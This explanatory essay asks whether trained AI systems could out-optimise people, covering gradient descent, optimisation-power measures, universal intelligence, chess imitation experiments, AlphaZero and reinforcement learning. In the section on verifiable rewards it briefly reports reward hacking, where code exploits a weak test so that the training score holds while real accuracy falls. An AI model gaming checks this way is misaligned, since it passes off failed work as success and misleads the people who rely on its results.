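# Could AI become a better optimiser than humans, and is optimisation what makes a system intelligent?

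## What do optimisation, learning and intelligence mean here?

Optimisation is the search, within a set of options, for one that ranks high on some measure. For example, engineers optimise the shape of a wing, and delivery firms optimise their routes. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) optimise a computer model with a training procedure that repeatedly makes small changes inside the model so that it scores better on a target. Today's leading AI systems were made this way. Some researchers see no reason for this process to stop at the human level, and expect trained systems to become better than people at steering events towards goals. Others doubt that this kind of training can match the way people learn, or deny that steering events well makes a system intelligent. The dispute depends on the meaning of a few terms, most of which are fairly exact.

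Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing an object x from a set M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where f ranks the objects. An optimisation problem therefore has three parts: a space of options, a ranking of them, and a procedure for searching them. For a commuter looking for the best way to work, the space is every possible route, the ranking is by journey time, and the procedure might be to try one different turning each morning and keep it if it shortens the journey.

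The main theme of Carissimo and Korecki's paper is that each part can go wrong on its own. The commuter's map may omit a closed bridge. Journey time may be the wrong way to rank routes if the commuter really wants a calm start to the day. The search can also change the routes it compares, as when an app sends every driver down the same shortcut and the extra traffic makes it slow.

Their definition requires the very best option, which real procedures seldom reach. The commuter may settle on a route that changing any single turn wouldn't improve, even though a completely different route would be faster. A looser definition is more useful for AI. An optimiser is a process or system that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering, compared with what would have happened without it. Its strength, or optimisation power, is how improbable such good outcomes would be without it,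 measured in bits.

### Gradient training

Machine learning is optimisation in which the options are candidate programs. The researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates this with Tic-Tac-Toe in the *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*. A programmer could in principle list every possible strategy, play them all against one another and keep the one that wins most often. The programmer would need to know which moves are legal and how to score a game, but not how to play well. Even for this game, the list would be far too long, because each strategy has to specify a reply to every possible course of play. Practical methods instead start from one candidate and improve it by small changes. Developers use gradient descent to do this for models with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

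One parameter is enough to show how gradient descent works. Suppose an ice cream seller wants to predict sales from hours of sunshine, using the model *sales = a × hours*, and a starts at 1. On a day with 2 hours of sunshine the seller sold 6 ice creams. The model predicts 2. Squaring the difference gives an error of (2 − 6)² = 16. Next comes the slope, meaning how fast the error changes as a increases, and calculus gives 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger a would lower the error. The update rule is:

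new a = old a − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. At 0.1, the new a is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The model now predicts 5.2 sales, and the error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes a to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03. The rule doesn't contain 3, the value that fits the day exactly, but the steps approach it because the error falls in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8, the error would nearly double, and each later step would land further from 3.

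A straight-line model doesn't need this kind of search because, as Cotra notes, a formula gives the best values directly. Neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple connected units, do need it. The procedure computes the slope for every weight at once, on a sample of the data, and moves each weight a little in whichever direction helps. Cotra compares this to trying every possible small change together instead of testing a few at random. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters.

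Developers do not choose what the weights come to represent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), optimisation may lead an image model's early layers to detect edges and its deeper layers to detect faces.

### Prediction, reward and examples in the input

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, trains it to predict the next token, which is roughly three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the training text. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. GPT-3 was trained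 on 300 billion tokens this way. A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on the later stages of training, writes that such a model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

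Developers then train the model further, often starting with imitation. They show it good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. Verma did this for a model that used a search engine, with thousands of examples in which a person searched, found the results inadequate and searched again. The trained model wrote well-formed queries, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

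In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts, a scoring rule grades each one, and an update makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable. The scores may come from human judgements, from a second model that predicts those judgements, or from an automatic check such as a proof checker, a software test or a comparison with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that uses automatic checks. Reinforcement learning can reward strategies that no person has demonstrated, because an attempt doesn't have to resemble an example to earn a high score.

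Reinforcement works only when some attempts score better than others, however. Verma's search model at first produced such malformed queries that every attempt scored the same, and there was nothing to reinforce until a short round of imitation fixed the format. Verifiable rewards can also fail when a solution passes the check without being correct, as when code exploits a weak test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as the only remaining way for them to fail, but it can cancel the whole benefit of training. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

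The word "learning" is also used when no weights change. Brown and colleagues put worked examples into GPT-3's input, such as English phrases with their French translations, followed by a new English phrase to translate. They called the model's ability to use these examples in-context learning. Training is the outer loop, in which the weights change and the model acquires general skills, and in-context learning is an inner loop that runs each time someone uses the model. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in the input and 71.2% with a batch of them, which beat systems trained specifically for the task under the same closed-book conditions. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning new tasks from the examples or recognising tasks from its training.

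Later theory has made the two loops look more alike. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that, for a given input, the examples affect the output exactly as a certain small change to the weights would if the examples were absent. The weights don't actually change. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to more realistic versions of the network. The two loops still differ in practice, because the examples stop affecting the output once they leave the input, while the changes training makes to the weights persist.

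### Natural selection, and the difference between a process and its product

Natural selection is the oldest optimisation process of this kind, and it has no developer. *Natural Induction*, a paper on how adaptation can arise, describes it as the differential survival and reproduction of randomly varying types. The options are heritable variants, the ranking is reproductive success, and the search consists of copying with variation over generations. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* points out that selection does not anticipate which design will suit an environment, because variants come first and any fit is a consequence.

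A single step of selection nevertheless has the same form as a step of gradient descent. Suppose half the finches in a population have beaks 10 millimetres deep and half have beaks 12 millimetres deep, so the average is 11. The deep-beaked birds leave 1.1 times the average number of offspring and the others leave 0.9 times. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, 55% of the next generation has deep beaks and the average rises to 11.1. This increase of 0.1 millimetres equals the slope, a 0.1 rise in reproductive success per extra millimetre of beak, multiplied by the variance in beak depth, which is 1. The calculation is slope times step size, as in the ice cream model, with the variance in place of the learning rate. The sign is positive because selection moves the population towards higher reproductive success, whereas training reduces error.

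Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives this common form for natural selection, gradient descent and several other methods. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it gives no reason to expect training and evolution to run at similar speeds or end in similar places. Both lack foresight, however, since each gradient step depends only on the slope at the current weights. Cotra goes further and considers machine learning closer to natural selection than to human learning, so Cotra mostly writes "search" and "select" where others write "learn" and "teach". Cotra adds that it is largely an empirical question which comparison will suit future systems.

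An optimising process is also different from what it produces. Natural selection produced both oak trees and chess grandmasters, but only the grandmasters plan. Similarly, a search produced the ice cream model, but the finished model does no searching and just multiplies hours of sunshine by 2.92. "AI is an optimiser" is plainly true as a claim about training, but it needs separate evidence as a claim about the trained system. A trained model that itself searches or plans towards a goal is called a learned optimiser. Comparisons with people are mostly about the trained system, because that is what writes the software or picks the investments.

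### Two separate questions

Tests, records and forecasts can help answer whether AI systems could steer outcomes better than people can, which is a factual question. Whether steering better would make them intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means, so no test score can settle that alone.

In one common usage, optimisation and intelligence mean nearly the same thing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, notes that since the 1950s researchers have informally described machine intelligence as having the problem-solving capabilities of humans. Anyone who means only that by "intelligence", and who thinks AI could become a better optimiser than humans, will readily conclude that optimisation is what makes a system intelligent. But many people mean something more by the word. Natural selection produced eyes and wings long before engineers could build cameras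 or aeroplanes, yet few people would call it intelligent.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a similar view of AI. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that language models process text with extraordinary success but have no intelligence or understanding. The Moritz College of Law's notice for a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, says more generally that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes, and that their makers have separated successful action from intelligence. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI will optimise better than people in every domain and still deny that optimisation is what makes a system intelligent.

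The psychologist Steven Pinker takes nearly the reverse view. In *How the Mind Works*, as The Atlas Society's *Steven Pinker, "Thinking Machines"* quotes it, he defines intelligence as "the ability to attain goals in the face of obstacles" by making decisions that follow rational rules. A machine that did this would count as intelligent. But in a February 2023 interview, Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers* (2023), he called the idea of artificial general intelligence incoherent, just as a "general machine" would be, and compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which are easy to picture but may be physically impossible. These views are consistent, because intelligence can be the ability to attain goals even if no machine will ever attain goals of every kind.

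New results affect the two positions differently. Every goal that AI systems reach ahead of people weakens Pinker's doubt. Floridi's 2023 paper also cited failures, including in simple mathematics, and those examples are now dated. By July 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Floridi's claim that such systems succeed without understanding anything does not depend on those failures, so a critic would have to answer it with an argument about what understanding is.

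## How is the strength of an optimiser measured?

A chess tournament shows which of two players is better at chess. Comparing a chess program with a delivery firm, or an AI system with a person across many kinds of work, requires a more general scale, such as optimisation power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed this measure in *Optimization* (2008), and many later proposals start from it.

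### Improbability in bits

The method needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome by default. Take the outcome that the optimiser achieved, and add up the default probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high. If the total is p, then:

optimisation power = log₂(1/p)

An optimiser's strength is measured in bits. An outcome scores 1 bit if the default would match it half the time. Each halving of that probability adds a bit, so 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million.

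Suppose a van has 20 deliveries to make, and a shorter drive is better. The number of possible orders is 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1, or about 2.4 billion billion. If every order is equally likely by default, finding the shortest one scores about 61 bits. A scheduling program that finds an order in the best millionth scores about 20 bits, even though some 2.4 trillion orders are as good or better. An outcome can therefore be highly optimised without being optimal. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Its atoms could make a better car, but almost every other arrangement of them wouldn't be a car at all.

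The score is meaningless if someone picks the ranking after seeing the result. Someone could toss a coin 30 times and then declare that the exact sequence it produced was the goal. That sequence was one of about a billion equally likely ones, so the coin would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, avoids this by requiring that the supposed goal help to predict something. The coin's supposed goal doesn't help predict the next 30 tosses. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, easily meets this requirement. Few people could predict its moves, but anyone who assumed that it played to win could predict how most of its games would end.

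*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds a separate measure on the same idea. In its example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it or away from it. The better the mouse's moves fit the assumption that it is trying to reach the cheese, the more goal-directed it is. A mouse that finds the cheese every time is highly goal-directed but not powerful, because picking the right side out of two scores only 1 bit.

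### The baseline

Most of the 20 bits in the delivery example come from comparing the program's schedule with random orders, which no firm would use. An experienced dispatcher groups nearby addresses and avoids the school run. Suppose one in eight of the dispatcher's own schedules is at least as good as the program's. If the dispatcher's schedules are the baseline instead, p is 1/8 and the same program's schedule scores 3 bits. The、other 17 bits disappear because the dispatcher's habits already make a schedule this good about 125,000 times more likely than random ordering does.

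Yudkowsky uses this effect to explain why people so often said that AI had made no progress. People give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. In effect, they use ordinary human competence as the baseline, so a program that falls short of it looks stupid to them even if it does far better than chance.

A random baseline has the opposite weakness, because adding bad options raises the score. If the list of possible schedules also includes every schedule with a pointless detour to another city, a random schedule gets worse on average, so the program scores more bits for the same route. Phil Goetz, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, made this point with a search for the shortest arrow. However large the range of arrows, the best answer, an arrow of length zero, is no harder to find.

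It can also be unclear what "by default" means. In his 2012 post *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair asks what the world would be like without the optimiser. Without the dispatcher, the van might stay in the depot, the driver might choose the order, or the firm might never have existed. A reader suggested keeping the optimiser in place and replacing its output with random signals. This usefully separates optimisation from physical strength. A paralysed person doesn't count as a worse optimiser for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would have raised it. Altair objected that random signals can do a great deal of damage. A car with random signals at its controls would lurch about and hit things, so a car that received no signals and stayed parked would look, by comparison, as if it had a skilled driver.

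No neutral baseline works for all these cases, so a score in bits is informative only if its baseline is stated.

### Resources and difficulty

The measure so far ignores time and effort. Tim Tyler, another commenter, pointed out that the best method is then usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. At a billion orders a second, a computer would need about 77 years to try all 20! delivery orders. It would score the full 61 bits, but decades too late for the delivery. Lower scores can take very little time. The same computer, trying orders at random, would need only a thousandth of a second on average to find one in the best millionth.

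Yudkowsky had already proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky instead treats these as resources used, so a system that gets the same result with less of them is more intelligent. By this standard evolution is stupid, because it needs millions of species and vast amounts of time to make improvements that engineers make with far fewer resources.

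Dividing an optimiser's score by the number of tries gives odd results, though. The best of a thousand random delivery orders scores roughly 10 bits, and the best of a million scores roughly 20. The score per try falls from 0.01 bits to 0.00002, so the same random search looks 500 times less efficient just because it ran for longer. It is usually better to give two optimisers the same resources and compare their results.

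Even with equal budgets, bits do not measure how hard a problem was, as Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pointed out in the comments. A tiny target in a huge space can be far easier to find than a bigger target in a smaller space, if only the first search gets feedback on which way to go. For example, correctly guessing a number between one and a million scores about 20 bits, whether or not each wrong guess is answered with "higher" or "lower". With those hints it takes at most 20 guesses, but without them it can take a million.

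Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is solving the problem, and that we should keep it separate from both optimisation power and intelligence. Writing a program like Deep Blue might be trivial for a sufficiently advanced programmer, but the program would win just as many games. Legg answered that, by that measure, a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score even though nobody would call it a powerful mind.

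Legg is right that this makes the scale unsuitable for comparing different problems. Twenty bits of route planning and 20 bits of number guessing aren't equal achievements. Bits from independent tasks also add up, so running one program for 100 vans produces 100 times as many bits as running it for one, even though the program is no better. For a single task with a stated baseline, Yudkowsky's measure still clearly shows how rarely the baseline would do as well.

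### How much better is better?

A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example where this matters, which can be restated in terms of money. Suppose a van can earn £0, £300 or £400 in a day, and each is equally likely by default. A safe plan earns £300 for certain. The default does at least that well two times in three, so the plan scores 0.58 bits. A gamble has an even chance of earning £400 or nothing. Earning £400 scores 1.58 bits and earning nothing scores zero, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher than the safe plan on optimisation power but earns £100 a day less on average.

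An obvious remedy is to replace the bare ranking with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed six properties they wanted from such a measure. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly. Neither the units of utility nor the choice of zero point should affect the score. It should be zero if average utility stays at its default level, and it should rise whenever average utility rises. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its possible outcomes.

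They proved that any measure with all six properties is just average utility, with the default set to zero and some choice of unit. In the van example, the default average is £233. Subtracting that from each plan's average and dividing by the £400 between the best and worst days gives the safe plan 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. This order is right, but the firm could have got it by comparing the plans' averages in pounds. The proof doesn't rule out a useful measure, but the pair took it as moderately strong evidence that a measure with all six properties can't also meet their informal seventh condition, that it be "interesting and not weird".

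They also describe a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an average result at least as good. To raise the van's average to £300, the smallest change takes the chances of £0, £300 and £400 from a third each to a sixth, a third and a half. That change is about 0.14 bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The gamble comes out slightly negative, as it should. This proposal gives an optimiser no credit for unnecessary changes to the probabilities, but it no longer gives each outcome a score that can be averaged. Anyone using the measure still has to supply the default probabilities and the utilities.

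### Averaging over many tasks

A measure for one task also ignores breadth. In 1997 Deep Blue was stronger than any person at chess, but it could do nothing else. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore ends by describing intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means getting good results from limited resources in many fields. Measuring this requires deciding which tasks to include and how much each should count.

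The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, show why counting every conceivable task equally doesn't work. They apply to searches that can learn an option's score only by trying it. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options, all such searches do equally well if they never repeat an option. For example, if each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever the first box opened contains, each remaining box is equally likely to be full or empty, so it doesn't matter which is opened next. Every strategy that opens two different boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements.

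These theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so they are no reason to think that AI can't out-optimise people. They also don't apply when a task's scores follow a pattern, which is true of most tasks that people care about. For example, swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes a delivery route's length only a little, so good routes tend to be similar to other good routes. A search that makes small swaps and keeps the improvements will therefore do far better than random trial. The theorems also don't cover a searcher who can use a map to work out the length of a drive without making it, and they don't account for how much time or energy each try uses.

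Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid the problem by giving simple tasks more weight than complex ones. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
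- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
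- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. A test-taker asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

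An example with two environments shows how the formula favours breadth. A simple game that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and a complex one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex game and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A plain learner that earns half the reward in the simple game and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program can exploit at least some regularity in almost any environment.

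Agents that plan ahead also score higher under the formula. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger reward sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K. A description of an environment shows that K is at most the length of that description, but a shorter one may exist. Ruling that out would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does,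 including those that run for a very long time without finishing, and no general method can determine this. In practice, researchers can only approximate K and test an agent on a sample of environments.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K, because the language determines how much weight each task gets. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, and that this number is small for any reasonable language. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy version, the specialist would score far higher than the plain learner if the language described the complex game in 3 bits and the simple one in 10.

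People might not do especially well on this measure. Legg and Hutter expect a person to cope with very simple environments but find it hard to say how people would perform in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula also ignores the resources a system uses. AIXI gets the top score even though its calculations would be far too large for any real computer, and it would score lower under Yudkowsky's definition for that reason.

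### Recovering from disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. The second condition is central to the paper, and a program that prints an excellent delivery schedule at dawn but is useless when a road floods at noon would fail it.

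One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls at night from a house under construction, the builders replace them the next day. Billiard balls and satellites don't recover from interference in this way. Moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

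This approach deals with a puzzle that the researcher Daniel Filan raised about bottle caps. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, where they would be very unlikely to stay by chance, so a measure based on improbability might count the cap as an optimiser. Flint's definition does not, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

Flint's definition also covers things that few people would call optimisers. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, since it gets there from many starting points and recovers from a nudge. Flint treats this as a weak case on a continuous scale. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope. A tree qualifies too, although it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. It regrows after losing a branch, and may regrow even after being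 cut off at the base.

Strength in this sense depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. This is harder to express as a single number than a measurement in bits, but it shows whether a system can cope with disturbances, which a single good result can't. Yudkowsky came close to the same view in the comments on the 2008 post, writing that there is little point in calling something an optimiser unless it reaches the same goal from different starting points. To compare an AI system with a person this way, a tester would change the conditions partway through the task and see which of them still finishes.

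### Conditions for a fair comparison

All these measures leave some choices to the person using them, and those choices can decide which optimiser scores higher. For example, the claim that a scheduling program is a better optimiser than a dispatcher could refer to ordering 20 stops or to the dispatcher's whole job, which also includes calming customers whose parcels are late.

The choice of baseline can't change which of two results on a single task is better, but it does change the gap between their scores, so it can change which optimiser has the higher total across several tasks. Suppose a program scores 20 bits on routes and 3 on customers, while the dispatcher scores 10 and 8. The program leads by 23 bits to 18. Suppose the same routes are then measured against those of ordinary dispatchers instead of chance, and the program's score for routes falls to 3 and the dispatcher's to 1. The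 dispatcher now leads by 9 bits to 6.

The result of a comparison can depend on time, energy and equipment. The program may produce a better route than the dispatcher if the van leaves in one minute, but a worse one if the dispatcher has all morning to phone customers. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough power to get out. Their software is equally good, but their effects on the world would be very different. The same commenter expected to be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but little more than a litter for carrying people on a desert island. If the dispatcher may use any tool, including the program itself, they can always match its route by copying it.

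The comparison also depends on who counts as "humans" and what counts as the AI. Yudkowsky observed that no single person or crew can produce a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science. An AI system might therefore beat every individual at some task and still do less than an industry can. If "humanity" includes the machines people have built, AI can't beat humanity as long as it acts as one of humanity's tools. On the AI side, Yudkowsky would compare Deep Blue with Kasparov, who was playing the same games, and not with the programmers, who built the machine once and could then win as often as they liked by pressing a button.

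With these choices made, a claim can be plainly true or false. One such claim is that, given the same 20 addresses, the same map and one minute on an ordinary laptop, a particular program finds a shorter route than nine out of ten experienced dispatchers working alone without route-planning software.

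## Why might trained systems come to out-optimise people?

The argument that AI will overtake people as an optimiser has four premises:

1. Training selects whatever scores better on its target, and the target doesn't mark the human level as a place to stop.
2. Human ability came from a slow, blind process that worked under limits on skull size, energy and lifespan, so it is probably well short of the best possible.
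3. Machines can have advantages that brains lack, including higher speed, extra hardware, exact copies, and a way to pool what the copies learn.
4. A system that beats people at enough separate tasks will also beat them at steering events towards goals.

The claims about biology and computers are the best supported. The claim about training is true of many targets, but it only rules out a built-in limit. The step from performing separate tasks to steering events is largely an assumption.

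### No stopping point in the target

In the ice cream example, the update rule uses only the slope of the error and contains no information about how well the seller can predict sales. If the seller's guesses are usually off by one ice cream, training keeps reducing the error below that level, because the slope there still isn't zero.

Language models passed the human level on their pretraining target years ago, but this doesn't mean they passed people at the tasks people care about. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models at predicting the next token of ordinary web text in two experiments. People guessed the right token less often and gave it less probability than even GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models for the time. Yet GPT-2-large could not have been trusted to plan an event such as a wedding. *The pitfalls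 of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

Some training targets have a ceiling near the human level. If people grade the answers, an answer that is better than the graders can recognise scores no higher than one that only looks excellent to them. A proof checker has no such limit, since it accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would have found.

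Progress can stop even when the target has no ceiling. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that gains from ProRL, the company's method for running reinforcement learning much longer than usual, shrank after thousands of steps. Performance then levelled off or even declined, although higher scores were still possible.

### Can a model trained on human text only match humans?

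In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. He is answering the common objection that pretraining is imitation, and that an imitator can't outdo the people it imitates. For example, a web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors, with one line reading "3127, 53, 59". Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply 53 by 59. A model reading from left to right gets 3127 first, and has to factorise it to predict the rest of the line.

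Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model has to anticipate the result. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting even human mistakes can take more than human skill. To predict a pupil's wrong answer in a long division, it helps to know both how to do the division and how this pupil tends to go wrong.

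In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader agreed that prediction doesn't stop at the human level but objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. People also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, but they get by because they only need to do it moderately well. A fair comparison would have to state how well each task must be done. Yudkowsky replied that the post was meant to answer only the argument that imitating human text can't produce abilities beyond those of its authors, and it does answer that argument. Another reader complained that real models, with limited size and data, may never predict well enough for any of this to matter, and Yudkowsky accepts in the post that GPT models won't factorise large numbers.

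The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem in a comment on the same post. He expected such predictors to become much smarter than people in the limit, but asked whether a model's most useful thinking would be used to predict what a person would say, or would appear in the prediction itself. Suppose a model answers a medical question by predicting what a typical doctor would write. Its answer will be about as good as the doctor's, and if the doctor would make a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it. Pretraining could therefore give a model abilities beyond the human level that don't show in its answers.

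A chess experiment showed that a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models were given no board or rules, and learned only to predict the next character in the record. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent normally scores over 90% against them. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

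The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are split evenly between six blunders. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always picks the most common move, which here is the best one. In effect, it takes a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their simplifying assumptions, a model that copies the proportions exactly can't beat the best of its sources, but that lowering the temperature can make this possible.

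A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 55% of the players make the same mistake in a position, the low-temperature model makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the 1500-capped games, which probably explains why that model gained nothing. They also stated that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The experiment shows that an imitator can surpass its sources, but it does so by making fewer mistakes rather than by playing a new kind of chess.

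### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without human games. It started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. AlphaZero chose its moves this way in games against itself, and training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the final result. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Because its opponent was always about as good as it was, AlphaZero kept getting useful practice.

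The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero became stronger than the other programs in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using one design for all three. In Go, nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for a program to follow. In chess, AlphaZero examined fewer positions than the program Stockfish but chose better which ones to examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, although each of its evaluations took far more computation.

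Verifiable rewards give language models some of the same independence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these rewards remove the need for human feedback. Training this way became more attractive as good human text grew scarce. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science was "rapidly approaching a limit". People usually still supply the problems and the checks, but they no longer have to supply the solutions.

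AlphaZero could learn even from random play, because every decisive game of chess has a winner. But a language model, like Verma's search model, has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Language models therefore rely on pretraining to make some of their early attempts succeed, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can take them beyond what they learned in pretraining.

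### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 5% of attempts before reinforcement learning, when it is called the base model. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero, so its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

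*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read a base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely solved and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses didn't explain the base models' success. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ones.

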